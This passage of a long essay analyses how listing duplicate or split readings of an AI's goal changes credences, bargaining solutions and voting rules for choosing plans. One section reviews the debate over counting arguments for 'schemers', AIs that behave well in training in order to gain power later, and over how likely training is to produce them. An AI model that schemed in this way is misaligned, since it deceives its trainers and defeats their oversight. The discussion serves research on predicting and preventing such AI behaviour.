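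Carlsmith also argues that the relevant length is what a goal adds to a system that already has a good world model. An AI that understands both people and videos already has those concepts, so it needs only a few more bits to point to one of them as its goal. The difference in length between R1 and R2 might then be tiny, and it would reflect how the AI's model is organised. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which shares its name with an idealised method of prediction that weights hypotheses by program length, rejects the idea that a particular neural network's simplicity bias is a proxy for "the" universal one, and argues that researchers should work out what each prior assumes. For readings, the assumption would be that designers tend to mean what is short to write in the chosen language. That may be roughly true of people who name their goals in a few words, but somebody would have to check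 it.

### What if no fact settles which reading is right?

A credence in R1 is a probability that R1 is right. If nothing makes either reading right, the credence isn't about anything. Armstrong's example of liberty may be such a case. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, similarly hold that the frog has no precise inner goal that could settle the choice between flies and dots.

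Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, separates uncertainty from indeterminacy for moral theories. The correct answer to a question about Chile's latitude is a range, 17° to 56° South. A single number would be wrong, and so would a probability distribution over single numbers, because Chile has no exact latitude to be unsure about. Carr represents indeterminate value by a set of functions instead of one. If we treat R1 and R2 as such a set, the studio and the clinic are each worth anything from 0 to 100, and the festival is worth 60.

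A set has no duplicates, so R1, R2 and R2 again make the same set as R1 and R2. But a set gives less guidance about what to do. Some decision rules for such sets forbid an option only if another option does better on some readings and at least as well on the rest. These rules exclude doing nothing but permit all three of the other plans. One far-fetched reading can also widen the range as much as a thousand sensible ones, so the choice of which readings to admit matters a great deal.

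Norton reaches a related conclusion, that support isn't additive under complete ignorance. If you know nothing about how two coins came to be on display, "exactly one head" deserves the same neutral support as "heads then tails", even though the first includes the second. On this view, R2 and each of its versions would all have the same neutral value, so splitting R2 would change nothing. But a rule that needs weights can't add or multiply such values.

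One reply appeals to betting. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), an online post, a commenter imagines a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The commenter argues that anyone who accepts the bet has an implied probability. The post's writer agrees that such choices imply something, but would hesitate to bet at close to even odds. The reply is even weaker for readings, because nobody could settle a bet on which reading is right if no fact determines the answer.

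An AI that has to choose between the clinic and the studio will still act as if it gave the readings some weights. If no possible observation bears on which reading is right, an AI that maximises a weighted sum of R1 and R2 behaves exactly as if it had a single fixed utility function, and the weights are part of its goal. A designer can still require the weights to be additive, so that splitting a reading in two doesn't change its total weight, just as a share split doesn't give any shareholder more control. The objection to credence therefore doesn't support counting entries.

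The designers may also be unsure whether there is a fact to find. They might think there is a 60% chance that careful reflection would lead them to R1, a 10% chance that it would lead them to R2, and a 30% chance that it would never settle. Ordinary credences cover the first 70%, and only the remaining 30% needs another kind of weight.

### When several routes lead to the same reading

Repetition can also be evidence. Suppose three teams interview the designers separately, and each team has a 60% chance of writing down the right reading and a 20% chance of writing down any particular wrong one. If one team reports R2, the odds of R2 against R1 triple. If all three do, the odds rise by a factor of 27. A programmer who merges the three reports into one entry without recording how many there were loses most of that evidence.

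The factor of 27 assumes that the teams are independent, meaning that once we know which reading is right, one team's report doesn't help predict another's. If the second team copied the first, its report adds nothing. If there is an even chance that it copied, its report multiplies the odds by (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 1.3, instead of 3.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than agreement on the right answer, since teams that didn't copy can also agree on that. If two reports misquote the same designer in the same way, one probably drew on the other or both drew on a third. It also helps to trace what the routes have in common. Two programs trained on the same videos may both arrive at R2 because of the same gap in the data, in which case their agreement is little more evidence than one report. One can test this by changing the data for one program, or retraining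 both on separate data, and seeing whether they still agree.

Independence can also be partial. De Blanc's ten searches began from different random maps, so agreement among them would have been some evidence that the search had not got stuck. But all ten used the same formula for mismatch, so they would have shared any flaw in it.

Evidence from independent routes should raise the credence of R2 as a single reading. It doesn't justify keeping a separate party for each report, which would count the same evidence twice. The 1,023 format selections aren't independent evidence, because one program can produce them all from a list of ten formats.

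### The dispute over counting AI goals

Researchers who try to predict what goal an AI will acquire in training have had a similar argument about counting. They ask what goal the system ends up with rather than what its designers meant, but the answer again depends on what one counts.

Carlsmith's report examines how likely training is to produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness, while an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. According to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more possible goals lead to scheming than to high reward without it.

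Carlsmith explains his hesitation over that step with an analogy. Bob went out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If there are ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, equal weight per restaurant gives an 83% chance that he ate Chinese food, while equal weight per cuisine gives 33%. If Bob chooses a cuisine first, the number of restaurants may hardly matter. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously but don't fix its probability. Large ratios can also mislead. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, but each step of training could halve the set of candidate models, a hundred steps could cancel the advantage.

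Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument for scheming with a parody of it. Neural networks learn to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples, but a counting argument would lead us to expect them to memorise the examples and fail elsewhere. With 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly every other problem. Belrose and Pope say both arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

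Carlsmith replied that a failure of counting in one area need not carry over to another. If Bob goes golfing in a city with a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not where he eats. Ruling out schemers would require evidence that whatever makes networks generalise also works against scheming.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or network settings that produce them. Suppose a program has N bits of space and a function needs only L of them. The other N − L bits can take any values, so 2^(N−L) of the 2^N possible programs compute that function, which is a share of 2^−L. Counting programs thus gives the description-length prior, which predicts that networks will tend to learn simple functions and generalise.

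Duplicates rightly add weight in this calculation, because a random search is more likely to hit a function with many copies. The same reasoning would help predict which reading a trained system has adopted, but not decide which reading the designers meant, unless they arrived at their meaning through a similar search.

Hubinger's correction leaves open whether schemers have more copies than other systems, and he conceded that nobody understands real networks well enough to count them. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) have since begun to estimate how much of the space of possible settings behaves almost exactly like a given network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance of hitting that region at random is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Networks that had memorised their data and generalised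 badly occupied smaller regions than those that generalised well, which fits Hubinger's claim about simple functions. The experiments did not compare schemers with other systems.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also reports evidence that a function's probability falls exponentially with its complexity, and attributes the large regions to this bias towards simplicity. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), it remains open whether the bias favours all short programs and how it affects practical training methods.

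Some researchers define a random goal without reference to any training process. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a random utility function from a distribution that stays the same when outcomes are swapped, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces one that rates all outcomes equally. Drawing each outcome's utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 meets these conditions. If the outcomes are happy people, videos and nothing, happy people rank highest with probability ⅓. Listing the two video formats as separate outcomes lowers the probability to ¼. The definition is precise, but the probabilities it gives depend on a prior decision about what counts as one outcome.

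The 2026 post on counting arguments applies Bertrand's paradox to the whole debate. A commenter objects that almost any reasonable way of dividing the space of goals leaves only a tiny share to goals that are friendly to humans. The post's writer calls this a counting argument about counting arguments and compares it to a case in biology. Only a vanishingly small fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The writer still grants that a count is some evidence, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how AI systems are actually trained.

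## How does duplicating a reading change a bargain?

An AI that has assigned a credence to each reading of its goal still needs a rule for choosing a plan. A weighted sum can give everything to the reading with slightly more weight, whereas a bargain is more likely to give each reading something. Economists developed bargaining theory for people who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make.

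*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes the standard model of bargaining, which John Nash introduced in 1950. It has a set of possible agreements, each with a payoff for every party, and a disagreement point, which gives the payoffs if the parties don't agree. Every party must consent to an agreement, so any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. The parties may also agree on a lottery, as when a couple tosses a coin to choose between the park and the cinema.

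Suppose an AI has one unit of resources to divide between people and videos. If it gives x to people, R1 scores x and R2 scores 1 − x. Without an agreement, the AI does nothing and both score 0. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two readings' gains over this disagreement point. That product is x(1 − x), and its slope is 1 − 2x, so the maximum is at x = ½.

Armstrong's cautious mix, log(R1) + log(R2), is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero, written in the logarithmic form that *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) uses for computation. Fixing that point at zero changes the result if the program for R2 adds a bonus of 1 whatever the AI does. Armstrong's formula then maximises x(2 − x), where x is people's share of the resources, and gives everything to people. The Nash solution subtracts the bonus first, because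 R2 would have received it anyway, and still divides the resources equally.

### Why copies gain in the Nash solution

If the list contains k copies of R2, the product becomes x(1 − x)ᵏ. This is greatest when 1 − x = kx, so R1's share is 1/(k + 1). That equals R1's weight when every entry on the list counts equally. Accidentally listing R2 twice cuts R1's share from ½ to ⅓.

Nash proved that his solution is the only rule that meets four conditions:

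- Pareto optimality: no other agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: multiplying a party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one does not, the parties still choose it.

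The last condition makes copies count. If three parties want three different things and have three units to divide, symmetry gives each party one unit. If we then rule out every agreement that gives the second and third parties different amounts, the equal division is still available, so the parties must still choose it. Apart from scale, the remaining problem is R1 against two copies of R2. The first party gets 1 unit out of a possible 3, a third of its maximum, while the other two each get 1 out of a possible 1.5, two thirds of theirs. The Nash solution thus gives two copies with identical interests as much as two parties with rival interests.

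Thomson (2022) reports in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash later had misgivings about contraction independence, and that the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected that the lost agreements may matter more to some parties than to others. They do here, because ruling out the unequal agreements halves the most that the second and third parties could get but leaves the first party's maximum unchanged.

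### Copies as a hidden weight

A weighted Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, each raised to the power of that party's weight. The ordinary solution is the special case of equal weights, as *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) notes for any number of players. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the weighted solutions for two parties are exactly those obtained by replicating parties in the ordinary solution. Vazirani gives the theorem in whole numbers. If R1 has a weight of 3 and R2 a weight of 7, the outcome is the same as in an unweighted bargain between three copies of R1 and seven of R2. *Invariance under Replication and Juxtaposition* (1989) adds that weights that aren't in a whole-number ratio require the limit of ever longer lists.

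A programmer who lists R1 three times and R2 seven times has therefore given R2 a weight of 70%, perhaps without noticing. Among people, the same fact creates an incentive to cheat, because a negotiator can often get more by sending two supposedly independent agents. (Merging can correspondingly cost a group influence, which economists know as Harsanyi's paradox.)

### Equal fractions of what each party could hope for

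Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two parties, based on four conditions that do not include contraction independence. The rule starts from each party's aspiration, the most it could get from any agreement that leaves no one worse off than disagreement. It picks the furthest point the parties can reach on the straight line from the disagreement point to the point where both get their aspirations. Each party therefore gets the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

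*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) says the Nash solution tends to react more strongly than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when one side has a bargaining advantage, and cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The two rules agree for R1 and R2, since each reading could get at most the whole unit and gets half.

They disagree once the list contains R2 twice. Both copies count every video, so whatever one gains, the other gains too. If R1 and both copies each get the same fraction t of their aspirations, then R1 needs x = t units and the same remaining 1 − x = t units serve both copies, so t = ½, just as it would without the duplicate. Kalai pointed out this invariance in the 1977 paper.

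But Thomson showed in *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) that the invariance depends on what replication means. If a party's agents have to divide its gain among themselves, replication also increases the party's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose R2's two representatives are R2A, which counts only videos in format A, and R2B, which counts only videos in format B. Each could get at most the whole unit, but a video that counts for one doesn't count for the other. Giving R1, R2A and R2B the same fraction t of their maximum now requires t + t + t = 1, so R1's share drops to ⅓. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, call the two kinds of replication non-conflictual and conflictual. Listing the same reading twice is non-conflictual, while splitting it by format is conflictual.

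Near-duplicates usually fall between these extremes. Suppose a video made for one version of R2 is worth 0.9 to every other version. With two versions, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives R1 about 0.487. With a thousand, R1 still gets about 0.474, because each version gains almost as much from the others' videos as from its own. The Nash solution gives R1 ⅓ in the first case and 1/1,001 in the second, however large the overlap. A designer who expects many near-copies but can't identify them all therefore has a reason to prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as long as the copies overlap. If they don't, R1's share shrinks even then, falling to 1/11 with ten formats.

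### Protecting the reading that does worst

Maximin, the rule that maximizes the lowest score across the readings, handles exact duplicates equally well. Adding a second copy of 1 − x doesn't change the minimum of x and 1 − x. Maximin's counterpart in bargaining theory is the egalitarian solution. *Problems of Fair Division and the Egalitarian Solution* (Lahiri, 1999) defines it as the outcome where payoffs are equal and no other outcome would make everyone better off.

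Including a different version of R2 in the list of readings can only add a constraint, so the minimum score that the AI can guarantee never rises. It falls if the new version is hard to satisfy. If R2A and R2B replace R2, the AI maximises the smallest of three separate shares, and R1 gets ⅓.

Versions that take more resources to satisfy do much more damage. Suppose someone adds a version of R2 that counts only videos shot on the Moon, and one unit of resources produces only 0.01 of such a video. To give this version the same score as R1, the AI must use 100 times as many resources on Moon videos as on people. R1 gets 1/101 of the unit, and Moon videos get the rest. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give R1 about a third, because it measures the Moon version's gain relative to the small maximum it could have achieved. Maximin uses the raw scores, so its outcome also depends on how each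 reading's scores are scaled. Without the Moon version, if the program for R2 awards 3 points per video instead of 1, people get ¾ of the unit.

### Dividing the weight among the copies

The weighted Nash solution neutralises copies more simply. Philosophers have already proposed it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, much as an AI may be unsure which reading is right. One possible rule for such people is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, repeat the objection that this rule makes the choice depend on how one counts theories. A theory with a credence of 0.6 beats one with 0.4, but if we divide the first into two versions with 0.3 each, the second wins.

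Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead treat the theories as bargainers and use the credence in each theory as its exponent in the Nash product. They point out that clones then have no effect, because xᵃ × xᵇ = xᵃ⁺ᵇ. If R1 and R2 have credence 0.5 each and R2 is split into two copies with 0.25 each, the AI still maximises x^0.5 × (1 − x)^0.5. In the one-unit problem, R1's share is also unchanged with R2A and R2B, even though they have to divide their gain. The table shows R1's share under each rule.

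| Rule | R2 | R2 twice | R2A and R2B | R2, R2A and R2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal weights | ½ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ¼ |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | ½ | ½ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Maximin | ½ | ½ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Nash, with ½ for the whole R2 family | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The last row assumes that someone has recognised the family and given it a total weight of ½ before dividing it.

The effect of a missed duplicate depends on the options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, which score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories. The middle option wins for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. In an unweighted bargain, one extra copy of the second theory lowers the first theory's effective weight to ⅓, so the middle option still wins. Two extra copies lower it to ¼, which changes the outcome. The festival, which scored 60 for both R1 and R2, is a weaker compromise and wins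 only while R1's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. A single duplicate of R2 therefore turns the best bargain into a lottery with a 1/6 chance of the studio, which has no value for R1.

### Every new party brings a veto

A party's gain matters little when its weight is small, until the gain reaches zero. With a weight of 0.001, a gain of 0.01 contributes a factor of 0.01^0.001, or about 0.995, which hardly changes the product. A gain of zero makes the whole product zero, which rules out the plan whatever the other parties gain.

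Suppose that R1 has a credence of 0.5, R2 has 0.499, and the remaining 0.001 goes to a version of R2 that counts only videos of people who don't know that they are on camera. Guests at the festival know, so the festival scores 0 under this version. A plan to hide cameras in a park scores 5 under all three readings. If the AI can't choose lotteries, it must hide the cameras, which scores 5 instead of 60 under both main readings. If it can, the best bargain is a lottery with about a 0.1% chance of the hidden cameras and the festival otherwise. This gives the third reading a score above 0 and barely lowers the scores under the other two.

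A lottery can't help if no available plan satisfies the small party at all, because every plan then has a product of zero and the rule can't rank them. Vazirani calls a bargaining game feasible only if some outcome gives every player more than disagreement does. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* avoids the difficulty by considering only agreements with a positive payoff for everyone. An AI isn't guaranteed to have such a plan, and it has none if all plans are equally good under even one reading.

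Opposed readings are worse for a bargain. With the magnet that could point north or south, no action is better under both readings than leaving it alone, so the bargain fails even if one reading has a credence of 0.999. A weighted sum would follow the likelier reading.

The veto is hard to remove without giving up the Nash solutions. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which applies bargaining theory to cooperation between distant agents, reports that the weighted Nash solutions are the only rules that combine scale invariance and contraction independence with a guarantee that every party ends up strictly better off than under disagreement. A programmer could drop all parties below some minimum credence, but this brings back the problem of counting. If the R2 family has a credence of 0.5 and the programmer divides it equally among the 1,023 selections of ten formats,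 each selection gets about 0.0005. A cutoff of 0.001 would then delete the whole family.

A small party can also do more than block a plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the condition under which a theory with low credence gets its way entirely. Suppose that R1, with a credence of 0.99, would lose 100 points by conceding everything and a further 10,000 if there were no agreement. If failure is no worse for the other reading, with a credence of 0.01, than R1's preferred plan, that reading has so little to lose that the weighted Nash solution makes R1 concede everything.

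### What happens if the readings can't agree?

People who negotiate usually have some idea what will happen if the talks fail. Moral theories and readings don't really negotiate, so a designer has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- A fixed outcome from outside the bargain, such as doing nothing.
- The anti-utopia point, which gives each party its lowest available score. One version looks at all plans, and another only at those that are Pareto optimal.
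- The random dictator, a lottery in which each party's favourite plan has a probability equal to that party's credence.

These all stay the same when an exact copy takes part of the original's credence, because the copy has the same lowest score and the same favourite plan. For the random dictator, this holds only if the original and the copy divide the credence between them. If each of three parties instead had a ⅓ chance of choosing, two copies of R2 would each expect a score of 67 from the chance of getting the studio, so both would reject the festival, which gives them 60.

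Splitting R2 into versions that differ is a harder test. This example adds a prank show to the four plans from the earlier table. The show upsets its victims but films a laughing audience, entirely in format B, and it scores −50 under R1 and 90 under R2. R1 and R2 each have a credence of 0.5 before the split; afterwards, R1 keeps 0.5, and R2A and R2B get 0.25 each. The table shows what the credence-weighted Nash solution chooses when lotteries are available.

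| Disagreement point | R1 and R2 | R1, R2A and R2B |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Festival | Festival |
| Lowest score among Pareto-optimal plans | Festival | Festival, with a 1/28 chance of the prank show |
| Lowest score among all plans | Festival, with a 1/6 chance of the studio | Festival, with a 1/28 chance of the prank show |
| Random dictator | Festival | Festival, with a chance of about 8.5% of the prank show |

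In the second row, the split changes the disagreement point. At first the studio beats the prank show under both readings, so the prank show isn't Pareto optimal, and R1's lowest score among the Pareto optimal plans is 0. After the split, the prank show is the best plan under R2B, so it becomes Pareto optimal and R1's disagreement score drops to −50. R1's credence and the available plans haven't changed, but its bargaining position is weaker because a failure to agree would now give it a lower score.

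Using the lowest score among all plans prevents this shift, but then the prank show weakens R1 from the start, even before any reading favours the show. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer the Pareto-optimal version for this reason. In their example, adding a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals should not affect a choice among three serious grant applications. Their version protects the bargain against bad plans, but a new reading can still change it.

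With the random dictator, the split changes every party's fallback. R2B's fallback is 22.5, from a ¼ chance of the prank show, so it rejects the festival, which gives it only 20. R1's fallback drops from 50 to 37.5, because one of the two video readings now favours a plan that hurts people.

Doing nothing passes this test because its scores don't depend on which other readings are on the list. But if it is the disagreement point, a reading that opposes all videos can block every agreement. With the anti-utopia point, that reading would start from the plan with the most videos and could gain from a compromise. Splitting a reading therefore doesn't change a fixed disagreement point, but a fixed point strengthens the vetoes that splitting creates. A fixed point may also be unavailable, because an AI that already runs a hospital has no neutral way to do nothing.

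### A budget for each reading

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is inferior to at least one version of a credence-weighted sum. One of their reasons is that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the decisions, which can happen even in a bargain that ignores clones. Their character Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts against human extinction. She gives equal credence to two moral theories that disagree about both choices, and each theory treats a different choice as much more important. If Jenny treats the choices as a single decision, the Nash solution follows each theory on the choice that theory treats as more important. If she treats them separately, the Nash solution recommends tossing a coin for each.

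Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, reply that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on at the time, which for Jenny includes both choices together. They also propose a different disagreement point, where the person divides their resources among the theories in proportion to their credence in each and spends each share as that theory recommends. When the resources can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket instead, which amounts to the random dictator.

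Budgets handle exact copies well. If R2 has half of the unit and becomes two copies with a quarter each, both copies spend their quarters on videos, and R1 still has its half. No one can gain from a trade in the one-unit problem, so the parties stay at the disagreement point and R1 keeps ½ however many copies of R2 there are. This holds even though Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution with equal weights. They differ from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in this, but call the difference unimportant for their purposes.

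It becomes important when the parties can trade. In one of their examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which wants more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets. The theories score her donations as follows:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
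- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its own half, the two charities cancel out and both theories score 0. The Nash solution is to spend everything on nets, which gives each theory 3.

Suppose Jane now lists anti-natalism twice, with a credence of 0.25 for each copy. The disagreement point stays at 0, but the equal-weight Nash solution moves 1/91 of her money from nets to contraception. With ten copies, contraception gets about 17%. However many copies she adds, it never gets more than 3/13, or about 23%, because at that point total utilitarianism would do no better than if the bargain failed. The budgets thus limit the effect of copying. If Jane also used the credences as powers, copying would have no effect, and all her money would go to nets again.

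But neither budgets nor powers remove the veto. Suppose Jane splits her credence in anti-natalism differently, with 0.49 for the original and 0.01 for a stricter version that objects to saving lives as strongly as to creating them. The strict version scores her donations −10f + 10c − 10m, so it accepts spending m on nets only if contraception gets at least m more than fertility, meaning c − f is at least m. Total utilitarianism accepts this only if 3m is at least 10(c − f), and therefore at least 10m, which is impossible unless m is zero. The three parties therefore have no agreement that improves on the disagreement point. Adding a version with a credence of only 0.01 eliminates the whole gain from trade, and all of Jane's money goes to two charities that cancel each other out.

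In a real market, the other two parties could pool their 99% and buy nets without the strict version's agreement, because they own that money. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe deals between pairs of representatives. Allowing such deals would avoid this veto, but the designer would need another rule for which parties may deal without the others, and the outcome could again depend on how the list divides the parties.

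## How does duplicating a reading change a vote or a parliament?

In a bargain, a reading with a tiny credence can veto every plan. In a vote, where the readings are the voters and the plans are the candidates, no reading has that power, because a plan can win even if some readings rank it last. Near-copies of a plan cause a separate problem, which voting theorists call cloned candidates.

### Following the likeliest reading

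The simplest rule is to act on whichever reading has the highest credence. The parallel rule for moral theories is called My Favourite Theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) raise the previous section's objection against it in *Moral Uncertainty*: splitting the favourite can make a rival win. Suppose that R2 (make videos of happy humans) has credence 0.6 and R1 (make humans happy) has 0.4. If the programmer divides R2 into a version that counts every copy of a video and one that counts each video only once, each with credence 0.3, R1 now has the highest credence and the AI opens the clinic, although both versions of R2 still rank the studio first.

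Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue for the rule because it gives consistent choices over time and doesn't require a common unit of value for different theories. They answer the objection by treating two theories as versions of one theory only if the person is certain of never facing a choice on which the two disagree. This test would merge few readings. For example, an AI that might one day be able to copy videos can't be certain that the two versions of R2 will always agree.

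MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case where the test splits credence very finely. Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She doesn't know how much extra weight, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions with 1% each. These versions differ in a few rare cases, so the test counts them as separate theories. All 98 favour the same option in the choice she faces, but under the rule she must follow utilitarianism.

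Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this case must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which Gustafsson rejects because it can lead them to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, but then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. That reply to the second idea is fair, but a programmer still has the original problem, because the available tests for whether two readings are the same give conflicting results. Gustafsson also suggests that theories containing an arbitrary number may deserve low credence. That could justify giving each version 1%, but together they still have 98%.

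Gustafsson now rejects the rule for a different reason, which applies even without duplicates. Suppose R1 and R2 each have probability 0.5, and the AI knows that it will soon get evidence that raises one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a plan worth 5 under the likelier reading and 1 under the other, and a plan worth 4 under both. The rule picks the first plan, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 whether R1 or R2 is right. The second plan is worth 4 either way. Gustafsson extends the argument to several other rules that avoid comparing units of value across theories.

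A natural repair is to choose the plan most likely to be best, by adding up the credences of all readings that rank it first. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favourite Option. It gives the studio 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so the split no longer matters. They say the rule isn't sensitive to how one divides up theories, but this holds only while the versions agree on the best plan. The programmer could instead split R2 into R2A, which counts only videos in format A and favours the studio, and R2B, which counts only videos in format B and favours the festival. The studio and the festival would then get 0.3 each, and the clinic would win with 0.4.

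The rule also ignores second choices. In one of the book's cases, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot if he is acquitted. The judge has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then a retrial, then acquittal; 34% in one that ranks a retrial first and conviction last; and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. The judge would convict under My Favourite Option, even though all three theories rank a retrial first or second.

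### One vote per reading

If each reading on the list has one vote, R1's vote for the clinic and R2's vote for the studio tie. Listing R2 twice gives the studio a two-to-one majority. If the list includes the 1,023 possible selections from ten video formats, videos would win almost any vote on which those selections agree.

Counting full rankings doesn't prevent this. Under the Borda rule, a plan gets a point for each plan that a voter ranks below it and loses a point for each plan ranked above it. With one vote each for R1 and R2, the festival gets 2 points, the studio and the clinic get 1 each, and doing nothing gets −4. A second copy of R2 raises the studio to 4 and the festival only to 3, so the studio wins instead of the festival, which was the compromise.

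MacAskill and colleagues give each theory votes in proportion to its credence. Exact copies that share the original's credence then have no effect, because 0.25 + 0.25 votes for the same ranking count the same as 0.5. Copies that add weight can cause problems, and they don't always help the reading they duplicate. In the book's example, a military commander has four ways to get aid to a distant town: bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in as things stand (C), or arm the soldiers much more heavily (D). The commander is unsure which of five moral theories is right. The table shows each theory's weight as a number of votes, before and after the last theory gains support.

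| Theory | Ranking | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

The Simpson–Kramer method compares the plans two at a time and picks the one whose worst defeat is smallest. At first this is D, which loses to C by 10 votes to 6. With the four extra votes, D loses to C by 14 to 6, and C still loses to B by 12 to 8. B now wins, because its worst defeats are by 11 to 9. The last theory ranks D above B, so its own extra votes have replaced the winner with a plan it ranks lower.

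In the book, the extra votes stand for new arguments that raise the commander's credence in the last theory. Four accidental copies on an unweighted list would have the same effect. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that this can happen under every rule that always elects a plan if it beats each of the others one on one. Rules that add up points for each position in a ranking, such as Borda, don't have this defect, which is one reason MacAskill and colleagues prefer Borda for theories that only rank options.

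### Adding up the scores

Rankings don't show how much better one plan is than another. A weighted sum of utilities does, but duplicates can change its result even more than they change a bargain's. When an AI divides one unit of resources between people and videos, with x as people's share, the plain sum of R1 and R2 is the same for every division. Listing R2 twice changes the sum to x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x, so the AI gives everything to videos. With the same duplicate, the Nash solution would give people a third.

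If the copies split the original reading's credence between them, the sum doesn't change. Computing that sum requires scores on a common scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every action at one of two extremes. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. Lockhart's method, applied across all possible choices, makes one lie as bad as forcing those 10 billion people to live in agony. Under this method, Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the ban were one in a hundred million.

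They recommend normalising by variance instead, by subtracting a theory's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. They say this gives theories "equal say", and explain why using a plot for two plans, where each theory is a point whose coordinates are its scores for the plans. Theories that give both plans the same score lie on the diagonal and have no influence. Dividing by the standard deviation moves all the other theories to the same distance from the diagonal.

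The equality is between entries on the list, so an accidental copy of R2 gets its own equal say unless the two share a credence. Even when they share one, splitting a reading into versions that differ can change the winner. Suppose R1 has 0.2 and R2 has 0.8. Using the scores from the earlier table, the studio wins by 80 to the festival's 60. The programmer then replaces R2 with R2A and R2B, at 0.4 each. The studio scores 100 under R2A and 0 under R2B, and the festival scores 40 and 20. On these raw scores, the studio still wins, 40 to 36. But R2B's highest score for any plan is 20, for the festival. Lockhart's method stretches that 20 to 100, and the festival then wins by 68 to 40. Normalising by variance also makes the festival win. The family's total credence stayed at 0.8, but normalising magnified the small differences between R2B's scores.

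### A parliament of readings

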